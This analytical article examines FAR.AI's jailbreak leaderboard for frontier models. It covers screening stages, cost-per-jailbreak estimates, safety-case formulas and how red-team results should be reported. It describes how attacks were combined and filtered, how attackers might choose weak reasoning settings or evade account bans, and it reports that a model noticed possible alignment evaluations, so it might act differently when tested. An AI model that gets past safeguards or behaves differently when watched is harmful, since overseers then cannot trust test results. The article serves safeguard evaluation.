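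A jailbroken open-weight model drafted most of the requests. Two outside specialists then rated how much technical sense each DeepHarm request made and how much harm it could cause. They agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have industrial uses.

FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak to check whether the models would answer anyway. Fable 5 answered none of the 360, Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. All 17 were DeepHarm requests. So when a jailbreak later worked on most requests in a domain, the jailbreak was almost certainly responsible.

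Once a jailbreak was in use, the obvious malice of a request no longer did much to protect the models. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that jailbroken models were not much harder to break on the Propensity requests than on the technical ones.

### Three stages of screening

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

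FAR.AI dropped weak attacks early, judging each attack separately in each domain. Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model. If no attack survives it, the test costs about a ninth of the full version.

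Some good attacks will fail the first stage by bad luck. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 2.7% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of eight. At 90%, the chance is only about 0.04%. The judge also misses some successes, which makes failure more likely, especially in biology, where a jailbreak that always worked would fail the first stage about 9% of the time.

Using the same eight requests to test every attack creates a more serious risk. Suppose that no attack works on 18 of a domain's 72 requests, and that good attacks work on all the others. There is about a 2% chance that five or more of the eight come from those 18, in which case FAR.AI would miss every universal jailbreak in the domain. A tester could avoid this by drawing a different eight for each attack, although the attacks would then be slightly harder to compare.

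The screening also discards attacks that work on only a minority of requests. Gleave acknowledges that universal jailbreaks may get too much attention, because a narrow jailbreak that reveals a key step could do a lot of harm. FAR.AI also tried each attack only once per request, so it would reject an attack that works half the time on every request, even though a second try could raise that attack's success rate to the 75% threshold.

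### Yields per attack

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |

An attack counts here if it was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, based on the number of jailbreaks found. But the expert tried only half as many attacks, so the advantage per attack was about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

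The gap between the two models also depends on how the attacks are chosen. Grok's yield was 3.5 times Gemini's with random attacks, but 1.7 times with the expert's. The expert yields come from one person's choices, and someone else might have done better or worse.

The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the ranking by success rate was nearly the same for both kinds of attack (a rank correlation of 0.93). This suggests that testers could use random attacks to find the weak domains, then spend the expert's time on those. Random search did not show which domains were weak on Fable 5 and Sol.

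Biology was the exception for the two weaker models. Random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for either one, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5. The judge had a high miss rate in biology, so these zeros are less convincing. But the expert's attacks had produced ten such jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, the previous version, so the safeguards probably improved.

Filters may explain much of the difference between domains. When FAR.AI sent the requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's developer interface blocked 97% to 100% of the biology requests before the model could respond, and none of the cyber, explosives or nuclear ones. Gleave says developers began with biology and need about a year to get safeguards ready for release. Harmful questions may also be easier to separate from harmless ones in biology. But a model can resist attacks even when its interface blocks few plain requests.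 Sol's interface blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests, and no universal jailbreak worked on Sol in that domain either.

### How FAR.AI gets to dollars

FAR.AI calculated its headline costs by dividing its spending on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gave $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Multiplying these averages by the number of jailbreaks gives a total random search cost of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

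Appendix B of the *AI Security Leaderboard* has a more elaborate estimate. It imagines an attacker who works through the candidate attacks in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*

1. **Price an attempt.** *c* is the average cost of one attempt at the developer's token prices. Suppose it is five cents.
2. **Count the attempts per candidate.** The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and continues to 103 if at least half succeed. FAR.AI calculated that 103 requests are enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates. If a share *s* of 10% pass the first check, the average is 17.5 attempts, or 88 cents.
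3. **Count the candidates per success.** *V* is the number of candidates and *W* the number expected to pass both checks. With 1,000 candidates and 20 successes, the attacker works through about 50, at a cost of $44.
4. **Correct for duplicates.** *R* is larger when the successful attacks share components. If the 20 successes count equally and any two overlap by 20% on average, *R* is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, and the estimate rises to $210.

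The last step is hard to justify for this attacker. FAR.AI argues that a cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number scattered. But if 20 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries the candidates in random order, the average number of tries to the first success is the same whether or not the 20 are similar. The correction is more relevant to the developer, because a single fix might stop a cluster.

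| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The method used to calculate cost can reverse the order of the domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with jailbreaks costing $24 on a simple average. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. According to the announcement, $58 was also enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested, but this can't be right because no attack was universal in biology.

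The dollar amounts also change a lot with the attacker's strategy. Gemini's median cost across domains is $393 with the eight-request check, $285 with a three-request check and $3,300 with no check. Grok remains the cheapest model to break in every version FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### The $14,200 lower bound

With no successes, *W* would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI sets *W* to about 3, the 95% upper bound for zero successes. If at most three in 1,000 candidates are universal, an attacker must try at least 334 on average.

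It is less clear how FAR.AI gets from 334 candidates to $14,200. Trying every candidate on all 103 requests would take about 34,400 attempts, which works out to 41 cents each if the total is $14,200. But an attacker who first screens each candidate on eight requests would drop nearly all of them at that stage and make only about 2,700 attempts, costing about $1,100 at the same rate. FAR.AI nevertheless gives the same $14,200 for attackers who screen and for those who don't.

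The bound is also the same for every model, although their prices differ. The random search on Grok took at least 40,000 attempts and cost about $3,700, so each attempt cost nine cents at most. At that price, the bound for Grok in biology would be about $240 with screening.

If the bound for Fable 5 is $1,100, the evidence supports only a gap of at least 11-fold with Grok in chemistry, well short of FAR.AI's headline that costs varied more than a hundredfold. The real gap could be far larger, because $1,100 would be only the minimum an attacker would have to spend.

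FAR.AI also says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. Strictly, this is a bound on the average attacker's spending. If three in 1,000 candidates worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within a tenth of the average number of tries.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

FAR.AI says its estimates assume an attacker who already has its toolkit. They don't include the work of collecting and adapting 67 components, writing the software that combines them or building a judge. An attacker could do without some of this, but would still need to recognise a useful answer.

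Labour is likely to be the largest cost of testing the strongest models. Gleave says FAR.AI needs "order of weeks" to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. Two weeks of one expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $12,000 before API charges.

The formula has no term for banned accounts either. The first stage alone took about 630 random attempts per universal jailbreak on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini. An attacker would lose about three accounts on Grok and 11 on Gemini at the rate assumed earlier, one ban for every 200 attack messages. Gleave thinks bans currently offer little protection because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit, such as $500. If a banned user lost the unspent part, an attacker would lose roughly $1,500 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, far more than the API charges.

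### How the settings affect the result

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Some included a follow-up message, but it was scripted and did not depend on the model's reply. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them over so many requests would cost too much. It acknowledges that they can work especially well on the most robust models.

Other tests suggest that this omission matters for the two models with no universal jailbreaks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, adaptive attacks caused most of the failures, while fixed attacks that disguise the request almost never worked. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had developed one for cyber misuse in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, so the two organisations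 may have attacked different versions.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing it. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, in the week of 13 July.

FAR.AI ran all the attacks through developer interfaces, which give attackers more control over the model's input than a consumer app does, so some of the jailbreaks may not work in the apps. FAR.AI also gave the models no tools and no long tasks, so the cyber results cover advice and code given in a chat, not an agent carrying out an attack.

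Gemini and Grok used high reasoning throughout. Fable 5 and Sol used medium reasoning in the first stage, and any attack that advanced would have faced high reasoning afterwards. FAR.AI says that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and Conley and Chang's results for an earlier Grok also suggest this. If so, the lower setting made Fable 5 and Sol easier to jailbreak in the first stage and can't explain why they were the two strongest models. A possible exception is an encoded attack that works only if the model reasons long enough to decode it, which the first stage could have missed.

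FAR.AI calls testing at high reasoning the conservative choice, and it is conservative for showing that Grok and Gemini are vulnerable. But it is the wrong choice for estimating how vulnerable they are, because an attacker can pick whichever reasoning setting is weakest.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI uses the results to support its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should have reasonable safeguards, so that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed jailbreaks reliably works in the five domains. FAR.AI says meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it shows the safeguards are behind the best available.

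The evidence that Grok and Gemini fail is strong. Each universal jailbreak worked on at least 54 of 72 requests, and the judge's false positives are far too rare to account for that many successes. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports a separate test in August that also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells security products, but it had no obvious reason to favour either model.

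Showing that a model passes is harder than showing that it fails. Even if all 1,000 random attacks fail, about 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts make it less likely that an easy jailbreak remains, but they can't rule it out. The result for Fable 5 and Sol is best read as "we found no violation with this toolkit", which is consistent with FAR.AI's description of the leaderboard as a floor.

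FAR.AI also claims that developers could fix the weaknesses it found with publicly described methods that competitors already use. Grok's improvement in biology makes this plausible, but FAR.AI didn't test the claim by adding the recommended defences to a weak model and repeating the attacks. Outsiders also can't tell which of Anthropic's or OpenAI's defences stopped the attacks.

Such a fix could also make a model less useful. FAR.AI's test wouldn't detect this because it contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Fable 5's interface blocked all 360 requests when FAR.AI sent them without a jailbreak, but it also seems to block some innocent questions. When Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched to an older model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced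 an index in December that measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones.

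## When a pass rate can support a claim about release safety

FAR.AI found it much easier to show that Grok and Gemini fall short of its standard than to show that Fable 5 and Sol meet it. Most red-team results have the same asymmetry, because one successful attack proves that attacks can succeed, while a thousand failures may only mean that the tester chose the wrong attacks. How strong a pass rate is as evidence therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. The claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

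| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards fail | One universal jailbreak that a second person can reproduce on the same version | An error in judging the answers |
| This model resists better than that one | The same requests, attacks, budget and judge for both, and a gap larger than the margin of error | Another kind of attack, or a larger budget |
| An attacker of this kind, using these methods, must spend at least this much | A search that matches the attacker's skill and resources and finds nothing | A better method, or a jailbreak that somebody publishes |
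| The remaining misuse risk is acceptable | All of the above that applies, plus evidence about the model's abilities, the attackers, their alternatives and the speed of fixes | A serious error in any of these |

A single universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every request, is enough to show that the safeguards have failed, even if the other 1,499 of 1,500 attacks fail and the pass rate is 99.9%. The tester should rerun the jailbreak on new requests, because the best of 1,500 candidates may have worked on the original ones by chance. If it succeeds on 30 new requests out of 30, the tester can be 95% confident that it works on more than 90% of such requests. Once the developer blocks the jailbreak, the result applies only to the old version, but it is still a reason to suspect that similar jailbreaks exist.

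A comparison between models holds only for the attacks in the test, since rankings can reverse when attackers use conversations instead of single prompts, or make a hundred attempts instead of one. Even the better of two models may be easy to break. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends shared benchmarks that also report how often safeguards block harmless requests.

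FAR.AI's estimate that an attacker would need more than $14,000 is a claim of the third kind. Even if its arithmetic were sound, it would cover only attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit. To extend it to any skilled individual, a tester would have to add adaptive attacks and several experts to the test, and then argue that real attackers know no better method, which is a judgement about people the tester doesn't know.

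### What the fourth claim needs

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the fourth claim, and no pass rate can establish it alone. The developer first has to know what the model can do once jailbroken. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rest on mitigations. A developer can't make the first kind of case for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded on 83.6% of a hacking benchmark without a jailbreak, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). With blocking switched off, Sol scored 83.0% under the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, so an attacker who got past the blocks with that jailbreak would have kept almost all of the model's ability.

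The developer also needs to estimate how many people would try, which red-teaming can't measure, and what they could get elsewhere. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why the alternatives matter. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, an attacker would have gained very little, even though the safeguards had failed to block something Anthropic wanted to block.

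Finally, it is unclear whether detection and patching will keep up with attackers. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, which gives its monitors many chances to detect the misuse. On deliberately hard test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of biological misuse and 80.6% of cyber misuse. An attack that evades a monitor once will probably evade it again, so the chances of detection in each exchange aren't independent. If they were, and each were 80.6%, fewer than one attacker in a hundred would get through three exchanges undetected.

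Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that covers some of the same issues. It would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people could find it. Two jailbreaks that lower a pass rate by the same amount could get very different scores.

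### From hours of red-teaming to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could combine all this into one argument. The hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, and wants to show that releasing it with them keeps expected harm below a set threshold. The argument covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

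Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, in whatever order and wording they like, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled over time.

The developer doesn't ban accounts during the test, but for each ban it would have imposed, it adds the time an attacker would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the measurement for illegal methods the team can't use.

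The next step turns time into risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model available and subtracts the risk with no model available. (The paper's formula for the second case contains the success curve for the unprotected model, but its definitions make clear that this is a slip.)

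Red-team effort enters through *p*(*t*):

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

A novice who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, the evasion time estimated from the red team's curves. A novice who persists has the same chance of success after the delay, but some people will have given up by then.

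As an invented example, suppose 50 people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt and make three requests a day. Each person's chance of success grows with the square of the number of days of useful work, reaching 4% after 100 days. Without an AI model, the chance is 0.2%.

| Situation | Useful days out of 100 | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | – | 0.2% | 0.10 |
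| Unprotected model | 100 | 4% | 2.00 |
| Universal jailbreak takes 10 days to find and keeps working | 90 | 3.24% | 1.62 |
| Same, but the developer blocks each jailbreak after 10 days' use | 50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| No universal jailbreak, and each request takes a day to get past the safeguards | 25 | 0.25% | 0.13 |

If a jailbreak takes ten days to find and then keeps working, the delay removes only about a fifth of the unprotected model's risk. With regular patching, the reduction is three quarters. Patching also makes the search time matter more. If finding a jailbreak took 20 days instead of ten, expected successes would fall from 1.62 to 1.28 without patching and from 0.50 to 0.18 with it. A pre-release pass rate would be the same with or without patching, so it couldn't distinguish the third row from the fourth. A red team that reports only the time to its first universal jailbreak leaves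 out how long that jailbreak survives and how long the next one takes to find.

Clymer and colleagues include patching in the test. The developer in their paper updates the safeguards every 24 hours after release, so in the test it updates them every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Otherwise a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the first update. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make variations of each one and give them to different red-teamers to see how well patching works against them.

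Testing continues after release. The developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that removed all protection. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to make progress. This result depends on their example settings, and a month would be too slow if a jailbroken model could help someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

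### The weakest inputs

The red team's hours are probably the best-measured part of this calculation. The number of attempts, the damage per success and people's willingness to persist are all experts' estimates, and the result is directly proportional to the first two. In the example, doubling the search time without patching changes the answer by about a fifth, while estimating 50 attempts when the true number is 500 makes the answer ten times too low. Clymer and colleagues call their approach "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They propose conservative estimates as one remedy, but warn that too much conservatism would amount to crying wolf.

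Several of the assumptions could fail when they matter most. The number of attempts is fixed in the model, and in the simulation a newly released jailbreak doesn't change it. But a working jailbreak on a public forum might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The set of harmful requests also has to represent what attackers would ask, which is difficult when there are many routes to harm. The method fits badly when an attacker needs only a few answers, or when an attack takes days rather than weeks, so it is better suited to slow biological projects than to some cyberattacks.

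The safety case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in public. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by observing that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That evidence needs regular updating. OpenAI reported that when Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure for a version of GPT-5.5 was 43%, but Apollo pointed out that the newer model may just be less open about its suspicions. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its pass rate will be too high.

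A developer that can't defend these numbers can still follow the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the safety case builds on. They set out a five-step process:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
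3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, using third parties to produce it or to assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and ideally let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

A red-team pass rate belongs in the third step, as one kind of evidence among several. The principles describe a process but don't specify how much evidence is enough. More than a year later, GovAI still found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It adds that current evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Access controls and monitoring determine whether an attacker is in the third or fourth row of the table.

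### AISI's jailbreaks and FAR.AI's zeros

In late 2025, AISI reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't conflict, because the tests differed in nearly every way. AISI's work on GPT-5.6 before its release is a closer comparison to FAR.AI's.

| | AISI's trends report | AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI on Fable 5 and Sol |
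|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Systems released up to October 2025 | Before the July 2026 launch | July 2026 |
| Attackers | Experts who adapted to the target | Experts who could also see the safety monitor's reasoning | Fixed attacks, two thirds of them random |
| Budget | Minutes to many hours of expert time | Often hours | One try per attack on each request |
| Universal jailbreaks | In every system | In every round, for cyber misuse | None |

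AISI's report covers models released before either of the two strongest models FAR.AI tested existed, so the dates alone would keep the two sets of findings from strictly contradicting each other. Safeguards might have improved enough in nine months to stop every attacker, though AISI's results on GPT-5.6 rule this out for the versions of Sol that AISI attacked.

OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported, and FAR.AI probably attacked the repaired system. The repairs may explain part of the difference in results, but differences between the attackers probably explain more. FAR.AI had also found nothing in GPT-5.5 with its toolkit, while AISI's experts broke that model in six hours. FAR.AI's chief executive expects his team to find universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems with weeks of work. Sol therefore almost certainly had universal jailbreaks in July, but an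 attacker who only recombined known methods would probably have had trouble finding one.

AISI's result supports the first claim in the ladder, that the safeguards of the tested versions can fail. FAR.AI's result supports the second and, within the limits of its toolkit, the third. Neither result shows how long a skilled outsider would need.

Less public evidence is available about Fable 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for it, but also that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 later recorded hundreds of successes against Fable 5 with one adaptive attack. These were on particular requests, so they don't establish a universal jailbreak.

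Fable 5 has also changed since FAR.AI tested it in July. On 7 August, Anthropic updated the model's biology safeguards to stop blocking harmless questions, and about 85% fewer biology queries were then passed to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic had said of its cyber filters that blocking some probably harmless requests also helps against jailbreaks, because an attack may unlock only those requests and nothing dangerous. If the biology filters work the same way, the update might have made them easier to beat, and FAR.AI's test was too early to show whether it did.

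AISI's pre-release tests don't cover Anthropic's next model either. The company chose not to submit it, the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

### Whether breakable safeguards are worth having

Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, which comes close to saying that safeguards provide little assurance if experts can always break them. The best argument for this view is that a jailbreak only has to be found once. One expert can spend a month on the search and post the result, after which a novice can copy it in minutes. The effort that the red team measured would then apply only to the first attacker.

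A jailbreak is also easier for the developer to find once it spreads, though. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer watches the internet, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price is within a novice's reach. A developer who looks this hard will probably discover any jailbreak that thousands of people use, and few novices can benefit from one that stays secret. The argument fails for a funded team that finds its own jailbreak and tells nobody. Such a team might lose a few weeks of a year-long project. Breakable safeguards can therefore provide real assurance about novices if the developer patches quickly, but they provide much less about well-funded attackers.

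AISI instead argues that safeguards give society time to strengthen its defences and rules. It accepts that they won't prevent all misuse, because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, and eventually somebody will offer that ability without good protection. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the moment when misuse becomes cheap and easy. This delay is sometimes called an "adaptation buffer".

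Cybersecurity is the clearest example of how to use the delay that safeguards create. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive work. OpenAI lets verified defenders do more with its models than the general public can. If these defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get similar tools, the delay will have been useful even if every safeguard eventually fails. Clymer and colleagues' formula can also account for societal defences, which lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage each success causes, rather than adding to the hours an attacker needs.

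The buffer may be short. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, as outside estimates in AISI's report suggest, then safeguards on closed models restrict access to a given ability for roughly that long. A jailbreak that spreads before the developer can block it would shorten the buffer. Several months is enough to patch a lot of software, but probably not to replace ageing industrial equipment or build up stocks of a new vaccine. The time-buying argument is therefore much more convincing when a developer can name the defences that will be ready by the end of the buffer, rather than just asserting that society will adapt.

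### When attackers move to the weakest model

Another objection is that attackers can choose their model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends greatly on the weakest model they can access. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI gain little by making their models expensive to break when breaking Grok costs $58.

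How much an attacker loses by switching depends on the models' abilities, which FAR.AI didn't measure. If the weakly protected model is much less capable, safeguards on the best model still delay access to its most dangerous abilities, which is why AISI emphasizes the most capable systems. If the two models are about equally capable, the attacker loses almost nothing by switching and the objection holds. The objection can also hold in one domain but not another. According to FAR.AI's technical report, random search found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in cyber but none in biology.

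FAR.AI proposes raising baseline safety through its Minimal Standard, which it suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. That could work for closed models, because their developers could lose customers if they don't comply. It would do much less for the safety of open-weight models, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Weaker models also complicate safety cases. If similar models are easy to jailbreak, a developer that measures its risk against what attackers can already get will find that a new release adds little. Anthropic reasoned this way about the Amazon jailbreak, and five of the eight models it named as able to reproduce the exploit were its own. Each comparison may be fair, but the comparisons can mislead when every developer relies on them. Suppose five companies each offer an equally capable and poorly protected model, and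 together the five models raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 a year to 2. Withdrawing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each company could truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk. A regulator should therefore ask for a second estimate, measured against a world in which none of the five is available.

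## What the report must state and when its result expires

Most people who rely on a red-team test see only the evaluator's report, so it should let them work out what the attackers did, which claim on the ladder the result supports, and when the result stops applying. The form below is filled in for an invented test of an invented Model X.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A skilled individual with ten accounts and 100 hours can't get usable help on 10% or more of chemical-weapons requests |
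| Target configuration | Model X, version of 2 November 2026; developer interface; default (medium) reasoning; no system prompt; filters on; bans waived but logged (180 in 40,000 calls) |
| Requests | 200 harmful ones, plus 200 harmless ones on the same subjects, of which the model refused 36 (18%) |
| Interaction format | Single prompts, and conversations of up to ten messages |
| Context length | Up to 64,000 tokens; the product accepts 1 million |
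| Attackers | An open-weight attacker model without refusals; three outside experts working separately |
| Attacker model's success with 1, 10, 50 and 100 calls per request | Single prompts: 1%, 3%, 6%, 8%. Conversations: 2%, 7%, 15%, 19% |
| Experts' results | One found a universal jailbreak after 61 hours and 1,400 calls, and it worked on 41 of 50 new requests. Two found none in 100 hours |
| Judge errors | People read all 1,100 flagged responses and rejected 460. They found no successes in a random 300 of the unflagged ones |
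| Stopping rule | Double the budget if more than 2% of surviving requests break in the second half. In conversations 8 of 170 did (4.7%), but time ran out |
| Access limits | 15 working days; no filter scores; no way to check that the filters matched the public product's |
| Redactions | The developer removed the filter thresholds. The evaluator withheld all prompts and the universal jailbreak's method |
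| Changes since the test | The developer blocked the jailbreak on 1 December. Nobody has tested the new version |

Readers can use the form to answer questions the evaluator didn't ask. At the logged rate of bans, ten accounts would last for about 2,200 calls, or 11 per request. With ten calls per request, the attacker model succeeded on only 7% of requests in conversation. That evidence alone might not have refuted the claim, but the expert did, because 1,400 calls would have used up only about six accounts.

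The form also shows a weakness in the judging. Finding no successes among 300 unflagged responses is still consistent with a true share of up to 1%, so the curve could be missing nearly 400 successes among the 38,900 unflagged responses.

Suppose the developer sums up the test in a press release: "In three weeks of independent testing, Model X blocked 99% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons." That is true of single prompts sent once. But the summary leaves out the universal jailbreak and the 19% success rate in longer attacks, which was still rising. It also leaves out that the model refused nearly one in five harmless questions and that nobody tested the longest inputs the model accepts.

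A fair summary needn't be much longer: "One of three experts found a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. We have since blocked it but have not retested it. An automated attacker with 100 calls per request succeeded on 19% of requests in conversation, and its success rate was still rising."

### A separate result for each configuration

The form covers one way of accessing Model X, but the public may have several. GovAI's June 2026 report on safeguards against biological misuse recommends that developers report separately for each major deployment configuration whether safeguards are adequate, because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms and access tiers.

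Repeating the whole test for an app, a developer interface and two cloud platforms would be expensive. An evaluator could instead run the full test on the configuration that looks weakest and replay the successful attacks on the others. If those attacks fail, this is only weak evidence that the other configurations are safer, since nobody has designed attacks for them. Averaging the results over all four would be misleading because attackers can choose the weakest configuration.

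Two of GovAI's seven recommendations concern comparisons between companies. The first is that developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate of false refusals on harmless prompts. The second is that they should report, in a standard way, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they are bypassed. False refusals also affect how long a test result stays valid, because developers have a reason to loosen filters that annoy customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filters in August. After such a change, earlier test results no longer describe the product.

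Under two more recommendations, developers should specify how safeguard requirements tighten as a model offers more help with biology, even within one capability tier, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations would give vetted researchers special access, with extra oversight wherever the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine evidence on the model, access controls and monitoring to show whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. A regulator would find a level easier to use than a 13-row form. But two products could reach the same level for different reasons, and a change that weakens one product might not affect the other, so developers should publish the underlying results too.

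### Grading severity

In a success rate, a jailbreak that yields textbook chemistry counts the same as one that yields a new weapon. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The system is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to help decide which software flaws to fix first.

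Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had already published its own early draft of a grading scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on the four factors described in the previous section and adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak takes attackers no further than the tools they already have, it gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

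Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The attack success rate would be the same in both cases, because the model would behave the same way.

A grade can also rise without any change to the model. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret may score zero for discoverability, and it gets the full score once somebody posts it.

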